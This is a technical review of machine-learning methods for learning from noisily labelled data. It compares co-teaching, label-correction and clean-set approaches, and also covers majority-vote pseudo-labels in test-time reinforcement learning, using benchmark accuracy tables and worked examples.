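Suppose A has half learned the wrong label "dog" for a picture of a dark cat, so its loss on that picture is low. A passes the picture to B instead of training on it again, so A's mistake does not directly increase A's confidence. But B now learns a little of the wrong label, and if B's loss falls far enough, B will pass the picture back to A. The exchange makes the feedback loop longer, and whether the loop breaks depends on how well B resists fitting the label.

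Han and colleagues expect B to resist because it started from different random weights. Training can end with many different sets of weights, depending partly on the starting ones. Two equally accurate networks may draw the boundary between cats and dogs differently, so one can classify an ambiguous picture as a cat and the other as a dog. When the noise is random, the networks may also memorize individual wrong labels at different times. Han and colleagues compare this to students, who spot errors more easily in a classmate's exam paper than in their own.

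They compared Co-teaching with the one-network method on CIFAR-10. Pair noise is an asymmetric type in which all the mislabeled examples from a class get the label of the same other class. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| | Pair noise, 45% | Symmetric noise, 50% | Symmetric noise, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.50 | 48.87 | 76.25 |
| One network selecting for itself | 58.14 | 71.10 | 80.76 |
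| Co-teaching | 72.62 | 74.02 | 82.32 |

The second network added more than 14 points under pair noise but only two or three under symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100, it added between two and just over three points in every setting. On MNIST with symmetric noise, Co-teaching's selected labels were only about as pure as the single-network method's, yet Co-teaching was slightly more accurate, which fits the idea that a wrong label does less damage to a network that did not select it.

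### Why the two networks become alike

In Co-teaching, the two networks train on the same images and labels, and each learns from examples on which the other already has a low loss. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, trained pairs of small networks on MNIST and found that the distance between their predicted probabilities shrank steadily under Co-teaching. Once the networks agree on nearly everything, exchanging examples changes little, and Co-teaching becomes self-training with twice the computation.

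Their remedy, Co-teaching+, adds a step before the selection. Both networks predict a class for every picture in the batch, and only the pictures on which they disagree remain. Each network then picks the low-loss pictures from these for the other to train on. The added step comes from Decoupling, an earlier method that trains on all disagreements regardless of loss. Decoupling keeps the networks different from each other but does not handle noise well, since many of the pictures they disagree on have wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 45% pair noise, Han and colleagues measured 48.80% accuracy for Decoupling, slightly below ordinary training.

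Co-teaching+ drops the picture of the dark cat from the batch if both networks predict "dog", so the picture doesn't further reinforce their shared mistake. But it also drops a correctly labeled dark cat that both networks call "dog", and they lose an example that could have corrected them.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes, Co-teaching+ was more accurate than Co-teaching with 50% symmetric noise (41.19% against 37.09%) but slightly less accurate with 45% pair noise (26.54% against 27.41%). It also did worse on web images. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies of 73.90% for Co-teaching+ and 80.39% for Co-teaching across three sets of web images, showing aircraft, birds and cars.

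JoCoR, a method from 2020, also selects low-loss examples but adds a term to the loss that pushes the two networks to agree, as *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2026) explains. It averaged 81.47% on the same web images, the best of the three. These results cast doubt on Yu and colleagues' view that keeping the networks apart is a key ingredient of robust training, since JoCoR pushes them together and did at least as well as Co-teaching.

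Still, some recent work supports making the networks different. *Imbalanced Medical Image Segmentation with Pixel-dependent Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that different starting weights guarantee different predictions only early in training, and adds a loss term to keep the networks apart. For text classification, *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) compared pairs of networks and found that two different architectures generally did better than two copies of the language model BERT. Pairs of BERTs did better the more their dropout rates differed, although a pair with rates of 0.1 and 0.5 did best under 20% asymmetric noise. Using different architectures probably keeps the networks different for longer than using different starting weights.

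### DivideMix: dividing the data for a peer

DivideMix combines the two remedies. Li and colleagues start by training both networks briefly on all the labels, then repeat the following steps in every epoch:

1. Network A computes its loss on every training example. Right labels tend to have low losses and wrong ones high losses, so the losses form two overlapping groups. A statistical model fits a bell curve to each group and gives the probability, w, that an example belongs to the low-loss group.
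2. Examples whose w reaches a cut-off keep their labels. The rest lose their labels but stay in the training set as unlabeled pictures.
3. Network B trains on this division while A stays fixed. Network A, in turn, trains on a division based on B's losses.

Step 3 includes some label correction. For a kept example, B's target is w times the given label plus (1 − w) times B's prediction. If A gives the label "truck" a w of 0.6 and B predicts "cat" with a probability of 0.9, the target probability of "cat" is 0.36. For an unlabeled picture, the target is the average of both networks' predictions. DivideMix then shifts each target's probability toward its most likely class and applies mixup to kept and unlabeled pictures together.

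Li and colleagues expect the two networks to stay different because they have different starting weights, divisions of the data, batch orders and training targets. But the guessed labels tend to make the networks more alike, because both train toward an average of the same two predictions.

With asymmetric noise, the networks fitted the wrong labels so quickly during the initial training, before the first division, that most losses were close to zero and no longer separated correctly labeled examples from wrongly labeled ones. Li and colleagues therefore penalized confident predictions during this phase.

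DivideMix was far more accurate than earlier two-network methods. On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, it reached 93.2%, compared with 67.4% for Co-teaching+. To see how much the second network contributed, Li and colleagues also trained a single network that divided its own data and guessed its own labels. The table shows the best test accuracy in percent.

| | Both networks, averaged | One network of the pair | Single network dividing its own data |
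|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 94.6 | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 93.4 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 74.6 | 72.8 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 60.2 | 58.3 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% symmetric | 31.5 | 29.9 | 27.7 |

The second and third columns give the fairest comparison, since averaging any two networks' predictions usually improves accuracy. Training with a peer added between 0.2 and 2.2 points across the settings tested, with the largest gain under the heaviest noise. Li and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that self-training has a disadvantage, but the disadvantage is small. The single network, which judged its own labels throughout, was still 25 points ahead of Co-teaching+ on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise. Most of DivideMix's advantage must therefore come from its other parts, such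 as mixup and its use of the rejected pictures.

### An average in place of a second network

Nguyen and colleagues object that a second network is "free in its predictions and hence hard to tune". SELF instead uses a moving average of the first network, which cannot change independently of that network and needs no separate training.

Some of Nguyen and colleagues' results support the complaint about tuning. When they ran Co-teaching's published code on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, switching from a 26-layer network to a 101-layer one reduced its accuracy from 81.85% to 62.58%. SELF's accuracy fell only from 93.70% to 92.77%. However, SELF also learns from the pictures whose labels it drops, which Co-teaching does not. Nguyen and colleagues did not test SELF with a second trained network in place of the average, so the comparison can't show which of these identifies wrong labels better.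 Results from DivideMix, which trains two networks, also suggest that such methods need not be hard to tune. In its CIFAR experiments, Li and colleagues adjusted only one setting for each experiment, the weight of the loss on unlabeled pictures.

DivideMix and SELF can be compared directly at 80% symmetric noise where every randomized label is wrong. DivideMix reached 79.8% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 69.91% and 42.09% for SELF. But Li and colleagues used a small validation set to choose the weight of the unlabeled loss, so it may be fairer to use SELF's scores with 1,000 clean validation images, which were 79.93% and 46.43%. On that basis, the methods score about the same on CIFAR-10, and DivideMix is well ahead on CIFAR-100.

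### Errors that survive both methods

Averaging a network's predictions over time smooths out fluctuations, but once the network consistently predicts a wrong label, the average soon does too. The best argument for a second network is that it can help in this case if it consistently predicts a different label.

How often a second network catches the first one's mistakes depends on why the first was wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong labels and each network independently approves a random 10% of them. One network alone lets 100 through, but only about 10 get through if both must approve. Now suppose 300 of the wrong labels follow a pattern that any network would learn from this data, and the other 700 are random. One network approves all 300 and 70 of the rest, 370 in total. Requiring both to approve only reduces this to about 307. Co-teaching and DivideMix don't require both networks to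 approve, so their protection is probably weaker.

Different starting weights do little against such patterns, because the patterns are in the labels. Chen and colleagues found that a network can reproduce label errors even on pictures it has never seen, so two networks trained on the same labels will probably both learn such patterns.

Co-teaching's large gain under pair noise is consistent with this, even though pair noise is highly systematic. At a noise rate of 45%, 55% of the labels in each class are still right, and the wrong ones are spread at random over the pictures in the class. The evidence favors the true class by a narrow margin, so small differences between the networks can decide which pictures each gets wrong, and this is when a second network is most useful. But if most of the dark cats are labeled "dog", most of the evidence about them is wrong, and there is no reason to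 expect a second network to do better. None of these experiments with artificial noise gives the same wrong label to most of the pictures in a similar-looking group, so they don't test the hardest case for both methods.

### Whether two networks are still needed

Recent results suggest that one network can match or beat two. Jo-SNC, from Sun and colleagues, trains a single network and uses its moving average as a teacher. It keeps a label if the network's prediction is close enough to it, or if the picture's ten nearest neighbors, judged by the network's internal features, all carry the same label and their own labels look reliable on average.

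On the three sets of web images, Jo-SNC averaged 87.10% accuracy, compared with 86.43% for CA2C, a 2025 method that trains two networks differently, and 80.38% for DivideMix. The lead over CA2C is small, and the methods differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the second network. Sun and colleagues' tests of individual components suggest that regularization matters more. On a version of CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise plus pictures that belong to none of the classes, training on the selected labels alone gave 56.11% accuracy. Using the rejected pictures as well raised this only to 56.75%. Adding three terms that reward consistency between two versions of a picture and between similar pictures raised it to 62.90%.

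The neighbor rule would not catch the mislabeled dark cats. If a dark cat labeled "dog" has ten dark neighbors with the same wrong label, and the network has learned to predict "dog" for them, the rule counts their agreement as evidence that the label is right.

Researchers still use two networks in applied work. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) adapts Co-teaching to filter the labels that vision-language models produce for objects in images. In astronomy, *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses Co-teaching to help separate real events in the sky from false detections. The paper warns that standard Co-teaching does not account for differences in noise between classes, and may therefore discard informative examples of real events.

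A second network can also help decide how many labels to drop. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) trains pairs of image classifiers on data with an unknown noise rate and uses the number of pictures on which the two disagree to set how many labels are dropped from each batch. This works only if the networks make different errors. If both have learned the same mistake, they agree on the mislabeled picture, and it is left out of the count.

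## The case for correcting doubtful labels instead of discarding them

SELF, Co-teaching and DivideMix all discard labels that look wrong, although SELF and DivideMix still train on the pictures. Some researchers think this wastes information and would rather adjust a doubtful label than drop it. In *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Chen and colleagues point out that every filter removes some right labels along with the wrong ones, and that even a wrong label can contain information about the picture. If someone has labeled an airplane "bird", the picture probably shows something that looks like a bird.

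The second reason is that a wrong label can still contain information about the true class, depending on the kind of noise. Suppose 40% of trucks are labeled "automobile" and automobiles are never mislabeled. With equal numbers of both, a picture labeled "automobile" has a 71% chance of showing an automobile and a 29% chance of showing a truck. The label is often wrong, but it rules out the other eight classes. Under symmetric noise, a mislabeled truck is as likely to be labeled "frog" as "automobile", so a wrong label contains almost no information about the true class.

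Correction also has a cost that filtering doesn't. Take the earlier example of 1,000 pictures, 400 of them mislabeled, and a model that predicts the true class for 85% of both groups, with errors unrelated to the wrong labels:

| | Labels used | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All given labels | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Dropping the labels the model contradicts | 517 | 510 | 7 |
| Replacing them with the model's prediction | 1,000 | 850 | 150 |

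Replacing doubtful labels gives 340 more correct labels than filtering them out, but also 143 more wrong ones. When the model's prediction differs from a correct label, the replacement is always wrong. Once every label that differs from the prediction has been replaced, the training targets are the model's own predictions, and training on their errors can lead to confirmation bias. Most correction methods therefore move labels only partway toward the prediction, or do so gradually.

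### SELC: moving the target gradually

Bootstrapping, a method from 2014, trains on a fixed blend of the given label and the network's current prediction, for example 80% label and 20% prediction. Lu and He (2022), in *SELC*, object that a fixed weight limits the correction. In this example, a cat labeled "truck" keeps a target of at least 0.8 for "truck", however confidently the network predicts "cat". They also object to using only the latest prediction, because it fluctuates for mislabeled pictures.

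SELC (self-ensemble label correction) starts each picture's target t at the given label and then moves it a little toward the network's prediction p in every epoch:

t₀ = given label

tₖ = αtₖ₋₁ + (1 − α)pₖ

This is the moving average that SELF uses for filtering, except that it starts from the label instead of zero. After k updates, the given label has a weight of αᵏ, and a moving average of the network's outputs makes up the rest. Lu and He set α to 0.9, so the label has 59% of the weight after five updates, 35% after ten and 4% after thirty.

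Suppose the network gives a cat labeled "truck" a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.1 for "truck" in every epoch. The target for "truck" starts at 1, and the target for "cat" overtakes it at the ninth update, 0.49 to 0.45. If the network instead gives a dark cat labeled "dog" a steady 0.55 for "dog", the target for "dog" never falls below 0.55. That target stays above the prediction for many epochs and pulls the prediction upward.

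Without checking which labels are wrong, SELC phases out all the original ones, including correct labels on pictures that are hard for the network to classify. SELF can restore a label it dropped, but in SELC the weight of the original label only shrinks.

Lu and He therefore want SELC to begin before the "turning point", when the network starts to memorize wrong labels. They estimate this point by fitting two bell curves to the losses in each epoch, as DivideMix does. The curves overlap at first, move apart as the network learns the right labels, and merge again as it memorizes the wrong ones. The turning point is the epoch when their means are farthest apart, and SELC starts about ten epochs earlier. Since that epoch can only be identified after it has passed, this seems to require a preliminary training run or a return to a saved copy of the network.

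The table compares test accuracy in percent for SELF and SELC, both with ResNet34. SELC+ uses mixup to train a new network on SELC's corrected labels. SELF's scores under asymmetric noise come from its own paper.

| | Ordinary training | SELF | SELC | SELC+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 81.88 | 91.13 | 91.18 | 93.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 53.82 | 63.59 | 74.13 | 78.62 |
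| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 80.11 | 89.07 | 91.05 | 92.92 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 48.20 | 66.71 | 68.46 | 71.73 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 18.10 | 35.56 | 32.63 | 37.18 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 42.74 | 53.83 | 70.82 | 73.58 |

The largest difference, 17 points, is for asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100, where a wrong label does narrow down the true class. That fits the argument for correction, but it isn't strong evidence. Early-learning regularization reached 73.26% in the same setting by adding a term to the loss, without rewriting labels. Lu and He left DivideMix out of their comparison because it combines several techniques. On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, DivideMix reached about 60%, far ahead of SELC+.

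Lu and He also tested noise concentrated near the boundaries between classes, where pictures are easily confused. With 35% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, SELC reached about 87% accuracy, four to six points more than the next best method. With 70% wrong, it reached between 44% and 47%, only one or two points above ordinary training, probably because the early predictions were too poor to correct anything.

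*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of such methods in general. When noise is heavy or wrong labels are easy to learn, early predictions are unreliable, and correcting labels with them starts a confirmation-bias loop. The paper's alternative, CANOLA, first estimates how often each class receives each wrong label. It uses these rates during training to give unreliable labels less weight, and blends predictions into the labels only after the loss has settled. SELC can't wait that long because its network would have memorized the wrong labels by then. CANOLA relies on its estimated rates to prevent this. The rates apply to whole classes, so they can't represent a dataset in which dark photos of cats are mislabeled more often than well-lit ones. On average, CANOLA reduced the share of wrong labels by about a quarter,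 so a dataset with 1,000 wrong labels would still have about 750.

### Robust LR and the errors in DivideMix

Chen and colleagues looked for confirmation bias in DivideMix. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with 90% symmetric noise and sorted the training pictures into four groups after every epoch:

| Group | Given label | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| I | Right | The given label |
| II | Wrong | The true class |
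| III | Wrong | The given label |
| IV | Right or wrong | Neither the given label nor the true class |

Group III stayed small, so DivideMix avoided fitting the wrong labels. But group IV made up a large part of the training set throughout training. In this group, the network replaced the given wrong label with another wrong one, and DivideMix then trained on many of these new errors as pseudo-labels.

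Chen and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias dominates the training. The four groups show that the network made many wrong guesses, but not why those guesses persisted. A network with so few correct labels to learn from would make many errors even if it never trained on its own predictions.

Their own method, Robust LR (robust label refurbishment), keeps part of every given label:

target = w × given label + (1 − w) × pseudo-label

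As in DivideMix, w is the probability that the label is right, estimated by fitting curves to the other network's losses. The pseudo-label is the average of both networks' predictions. Robust LR has no cut-off and blends every label, whereas DivideMix blends only the labels it keeps. If an airplane is labeled "bird", w is 0.3, and the pseudo-label is 0.8 for "airplane" and 0.15 for "bird", the target is 0.56 for "airplane" and about 0.41 for "bird".

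Under heavy noise, Robust LR first sharpens the pseudo-label by cubing each probability and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. This turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.77 and 0.23. Sharpening helps the networks reach definite predictions, but it also makes them more confident in wrong ones.

On CIFAR-10, Robust LR improved on DivideMix by about one point at 50% and 80% symmetric noise, but at 90% noise it raised accuracy from 76.0% to 92.8%. Most of that larger gain probably came from stronger data augmentation, meaning larger random changes to the training pictures, since AugDesc, an earlier method with the same augmentation, had already reached 89.6%. On CIFAR-100 at 90% noise, DivideMix scored 31.5%, AugDesc 36.8% and Robust LR 37.5%.

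Chen and colleagues also removed or simplified one component at a time. The table gives the best test accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise.

| | 20% noise | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust LR | 96.5 | 95.8 | 94.5 | 92.8 |
| Either the label or the pseudo-label, no blend | 96.3 | 95.8 | 94.5 | 73.8 |
| Equal blend for every picture | 94.6 | 91.4 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| One network | 96.4 | 95.7 | 94.3 | 82.8 |
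| Basic augmentation only | 92.6 | 88.1 | 65.3 | 48.7 |

Blending made almost no difference up to 80% noise. At 90% noise, training without blending became unstable and ended at 23.9%. In some rounds the fitted curves rated more than 95% of the labels as probably right, although about 81% were wrong. Chen and colleagues note that further tuning can stabilize training, so blending seems useful mainly as protection against a bad estimate of w.

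Wrong labels under symmetric noise contain almost no information about the correct label, so these experiments do not test whether a label like "bird" for an airplane is worth keeping. They also do not compare correction with filtering, because the version without blending still replaces each rejected label with a pseudo-label.

### Finding a wrong label and finding the right one

Nguyen and colleagues argued in defense of SELF that detecting a wrong label is easier than finding the right one among many classes. A network might give a picture labeled "bridge" a probability of 0.01 for "bridge", 0.35 for "snake", 0.33 for "worm" and 0.31 for "lizard". The label is almost certainly wrong, but "snake", the best replacement, is also more likely wrong than right.

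Measurements by Fan and Li support this. They checked how often the pseudo-label was the true class for mislabeled pictures that Robust LR had flagged as doubtful. At 50% symmetric noise, it was right for 96.4% of these pictures on CIFAR-10 but only 72.9% on CIFAR-100. At 80% noise on CIFAR-100, it was right for 42.4%. The number of classes may not be the only reason for the gap between the datasets, since CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many pictures per class.

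The gap is larger for human errors. When Fan and Li ran an improved version of Robust LR on CIFAR-100N, the human-labeled version of CIFAR-100, it flagged 10,466 labels as doubtful, and 9,993 of these (95%) were wrong. For those pictures, the pseudo-label was right only 60% of the time. Dropping the 10,466 labels would have removed fewer than 500 right ones, while replacing them all would have added about 6,000 right labels and at least 4,000 wrong ones.

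*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for a different method, which examines networks that have already memorized their labels. The method computes which weights a picture's label would change, and in what proportions, and compares this pattern with the average for each class. If another class fits better, it flags the label and proposes that class. Between 94% and 98% of the flagged labels were wrong, but the proposed class was the true one for only 39% to 93% of all wrong labels, depending on the dataset and network, with a median of 73%. Removing the flagged examples and retraining raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average.

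Their results also suggest that the most informative wrong labels are the hardest to find. In CIFAR-100N, the method flagged 54% of the errors between classes in different broad groups, but only 28% of those between classes in the same group, where the wrong label is closest to the true one.

Correcting doubtful labels can still work better than discarding them when a filter lets too many errors through. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that, at 20% instance-dependent noise, Co-teaching kept nearly all the correct labels in one class of images but did no better on that class than ordinary training. It also kept many wrong labels because those images had low losses. DISC, which both selects and corrects labels, trained on the correct label for nearly every image in the class and had the highest accuracy on it. However, *Benchmarking noisy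 label detection methods* (2025) cautions that relabeling is often imperfect and can introduce new errors.

In practice, discarding and correcting labels overlap. After SELF drops a label, the consistency loss still moves the network's prediction for that picture closer to its teacher's, and Nguyen and colleagues call this a variant of label correction. Researchers still disagree about how strongly a network should train on its own guess once it has rejected the label.

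### One score for two sources

SELC, DivideMix and Robust LR use a single number to split the training target between the given label and the model's guess, or pseudo-label. Fan and Li object that any weight taken from the label then goes to the pseudo-label, which comes from a model trained on the same noisy labels and may be just as unreliable. They show that shifting weight to the pseudo-label improves the ratio of right to wrong supervision only if the pseudo-label is more likely to be right than the given label. If the given label has a 40% chance of being right and the pseudo-label 30%, an accurate score for the given label would be 0.4, which would still leave 60% of the weight on the pseudo-label.

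New methods continue to use a single score. *LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026) learns a trust value for each picture during training. The value rises if the loss on the given label is below the entropy of the prediction, a measure of the network's uncertainty, and falls if it is above. If the network gives a dark cat 0.55 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat", the entropy is 0.69. Trust then rises if the picture is wrongly labelled "dog" (loss 0.60) and falls if it is correctly labelled "cat" (loss 0.80). Moturu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's confident predictions can match a systematic error. LiNC limits the damage by correcting labels only in the least trusted of three groups, but their experiments used only symmetric noise.

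Fan and Li illustrate the problem with CIFAR-100N labels that were supposed to be right because they had high scores. When such a label was wrong, the pseudo-label repeated it 99.7% of the time. Across all the high-scoring examples, the pseudo-label was correct for 74.7% and confidently wrong for 19.2%. In a similar check on 800 clothing pictures from online shops, with GPT-5.6 supplying the reference labels, pseudo-labels for high-scoring examples were right 80% of the time.

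These figures show that a high score doesn't make the pseudo-label reliable, but they are less relevant to the objection, which concerns labels with low scores. When the label and the pseudo-label agree, the division of weight between them makes no difference. The 60% accuracy on distrusted labels is better evidence for Fan and Li's point.

Their method, TRACE, scores the two sources separately:

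weight of the given label = s_label

weight of the pseudo-label = (1 − s_label) × s_pseudo

The label's score combines its loss, whether the two networks agree, and whether the picture keeps the same neighbors from layer to layer. TRACE divides the weights of the label and the pseudo-label by their sum to get the target, and uses the sum to set how much the picture counts in training. If s_label is 0.2 and s_pseudo is 0.4, the weights are 0.2 and 0.32, so the picture counts about half as much as one with a fully trusted label. With a single score, the pseudo-label would have had a weight of 0.8.

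The use of neighbors comes from an experiment on how much wrong labels affect the features at different depths of the network. Fan and Li computed the average internal features of each class, once with the true labels and once with the given ones. They checked whether each mislabeled picture was closer to the average for its wrong label or for its true class. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, 29.0% were closer to the wrong class in the first block of a ResNet-18 and 99.7% in the last. Pseudo-labels come from the end of the network, where the wrong labels have had the most influence.

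The pattern was similar in most of the other architectures, but in MobileNetV2 only 20.9% were closer to the wrong class in the last block. Any network that has memorized its labels should also have a high figure, because its last layers must separate the pictures by those labels. The figure may be lower when correction has prevented memorization.

Adding TRACE to four existing methods raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points on artificial noise. Three of those methods were also tested on human labels, where the gain was 0.5 to 0.6 points. Scoring the pseudo-label separately accounts for only part of the gain. On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, that change alone raised final accuracy from 75.86% to 76.10%, while a better score for the given label had a larger effect.

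TRACE did improve the pseudo-labels themselves in that setting. Where the distrusted label really was wrong, pseudo-label accuracy rose from 72.9% to 84.7%, although the two figures cover somewhat different pictures because the set of distrusted labels differs between methods. On CIFAR-100N, accuracy rose only from 59.7% to 60.4%.

The gain on human errors may be small partly because s_pseudo is just the model's own confidence, measured as the highest probability in the pseudo-label. Fan and Li use the early layers only to judge the given label, and they state that s_pseudo does not certify that a pseudo-label is right. It filters out low-confidence guesses but not confident errors. If the networks have learned to label dark cats "dog" with a probability of 0.90, and a dark cat correctly labeled "cat" gets an s_label of 0.2, TRACE gives the pseudo-label 78% of the target.

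## The case for evidence from outside the model

TRACE judges the dark cat using only numbers from networks that have already learned to call such cats "dog". Averaging over epochs, adding a second network and moving a target gradually all have the same problem, because they compare each label with predictions learned from the same labels. A fourth group of researchers concludes that no internal check can expose an error that a model has firmly learned. Some of the evidence then has to come from a source that did not learn the error, such as a person who checks a few labels or a program that recomputes an answer.

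Outside evidence takes more work to collect than a model's own predictions, so whether it is worth collecting depends on how much the model needs and how reliable the evidence is.

### Why more votes can entrench a wrong answer

The problem is easiest to analyze in language models, which are programs that generate text. They choose each word partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues used this variation in a training method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The model answers a question many times without being given the correct answer. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer. Like SELF's moving average, this vote smooths out differences between individual predictions.

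Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways a majority vote among a model's sampled answers can go wrong. The sample may be unrepresentative, so that the winner is not the model's most likely answer, or the most likely answer may itself be wrong.

For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the chance that a single answer is right, m the number of votes, and γ a positive margin. Wang and colleagues proved two bounds:

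if ρ ≥ ½ + γ, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2mγ²)

if ρ ≤ ½ − γ, the majority is wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²)

The exponential term limits the sampling variation, which shrinks quickly as votes are added. More votes therefore make a wrong majority less likely if the model favors the right answer. If it favors the wrong answer, the majority is right only when the sample is unrepresentative, and that happens less often with more votes. The table gives the exact chance of a wrong majority.

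| Votes | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

The bounds are loose. For 101 votes, they guarantee only that the error is at most 13% in the middle column and at least 87% in the right column.

The 40% example also depends on having only two answers. If the model's wrong answers were spread over dozens of numbers, a right answer with 40% of the votes would usually win. Voting and the early-learning argument both fail when the wrong answers agree with one another.

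As the number of votes per question grows, the share of wrong pseudo-labels approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong. If that answer is wrong on 30 questions in 100, about 30 pseudo-labels stay wrong however many votes are taken. Collecting more questions of the same kind does not lower the share either.

Wang and colleagues add that it is generally impossible to tell from the votes whether a model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a model attempts two questions many times, and on each it answers "12" in 90% of attempts and "15" in the rest. The right answer is 12 for the first question and 15 for the second. Agreement, entropy and every other statistic of the answers are the same for both questions, so any rule based on them that accepts the correct majority answer to the first also accepts the wrong one to the second.

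They observed this when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on AIME25, the 30 problems of a 2025 US mathematics contest. The share of answers that matched the majority rose steadily toward 100%, while almost all the pseudo-labels remained wrong. Accuracy fell from 0.8% before training to zero. It started too low to fall much, but the run shows that agreement can become nearly complete without any gain in correctness.

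The same model started with higher accuracy on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, but TTRL reduced it from 39.5% to 10.9%. A method by Wang and colleagues that makes more cautious updates when the votes are split raised accuracy to 45.3%, also without outside evidence. Majority voting can therefore fail even when the model does not consistently give the same wrong answer. On AIME25, where the pseudo-labels were nearly all wrong, the cautious method collapsed as well.

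The bounds also describe a model at one moment, and training changes the model. In some runs, models learned to solve problems on which their first majority answer had been wrong, possibly because they had learned from related problems. Similarly, SELF restores the label of an unusual kitten after the network has learned from easier cats. An error can disappear this way if other examples contradict it, but the votes on a question don't show whether an error will disappear or grow.

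The argument covers only a model's answers, but a network's internal features may contain information that its answers do not. Fan and Li found that a network's early layers often still place a mislabeled picture near its true class. Using that information requires a way to tell when the features are right and the final prediction is wrong, and a few checked labels can provide one.

### A small clean set that steers label correction

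How much a clean set helps depends on how it is used. SELF gained ten points on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise from 1,000 clean images that it used only to choose among models. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026) uses a clean set to learn how to correct the other labels.

This is harder than it sounds, because the clean images have no wrong labels to learn from. Their method therefore simulates some:

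1. Train a classifier with two output layers that share the same internal features. One learns the corrected labels, which at the start are just the given ones. The other learns the original noisy labels.
2. Apply the second output layer to the clean images. This predicts which label each image would probably have received from the noisy source.
3. Train a small correction network on the clean images. It receives the simulated noisy label and the classifier's internal features, and learns to output the checked label.
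4. Apply the correction network to the noisy training set. Blend its output with the original labels and all earlier corrections, using the weights that work best on a fifth of the clean set held back for this purpose.

On CIFAR, the classifier trains for 40 epochs before the first correction, and steps 2 to 4 then repeat every five epochs.

If most dark cats in the training set are labeled "dog", the second output layer also predicts "dog" for the dark cats in the clean set, whose checked label is "cat". The correction network can therefore learn that the label "dog" together with the features of a dark cat means "cat", and apply this to the mislabeled pictures. The earlier methods couldn't learn this because nothing in their training data contradicted the pattern strongly enough. But the clean set has to contain some dark cats. A clean set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images has about 500 cats, so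 if one cat in twenty is dark, it has about 25 dark cats. A clean set with ten images per class might have none.

Lin and colleagues tested both sizes on CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, in percent.

| | Ordinary training | 5,000 clean images | 1,000 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% symmetric | 45.80 | 62.36 | 58.54 |
| 40% asymmetric | 46.62 | 66.76 | 60.52 |
| 40% instance-dependent | 40.09 | 63.58 | 55.43 |
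| 60% instance-dependent | 20.88 | 54.97 | 46.51 |

The gains were largest for instance-dependent noise. On CIFAR-10 with 60% instance-dependent noise, accuracy rose from 39.72% to 85.24%.

A clean set does not seem worth collecting when label errors are random. At 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, SELF reached 66.71% and SELC 68.46% without clean images, while Lin and colleagues reached 62.36% with 5,000 clean images and the same type of network. The comparison is rough because training settings differed, but the gap is large. Lin and colleagues compared their method only with others that use clean data, so it is unknown how SELF or SELC would have done on their instance-dependent noise. With 1,000 clean images, their method did not always beat even the methods they tested. At 40% instance-dependent noise, L2B, which uses clean images to set how much weight each label gets, scored higher,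 at 58.79%.

Lin and colleagues also prove that the best weighted blend of the original labels and their corrections has an expected loss no higher than that of any one of them, because the blend could give that one all the weight. Correction should therefore never make things worse than using the original labels. In practice, the guarantee holds only approximately, because the method has to estimate the best weights from a small set of held-back clean images, 1,000 in the larger experiment and 200 (two per class) in the smaller one. Blending still helped a great deal when clean images were scarce. With 1,000 of them and 60% symmetric noise, accuracy fell from 43.50% to 21.54% when the method used only the latest correction instead of the blend.

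Another test supports the idea that internal features contain information missing from the final prediction. With 5,000 clean images and 60% symmetric noise, accuracy was 50.74% when the correction network received these features and 28.32% when it received the classifier's output probabilities.

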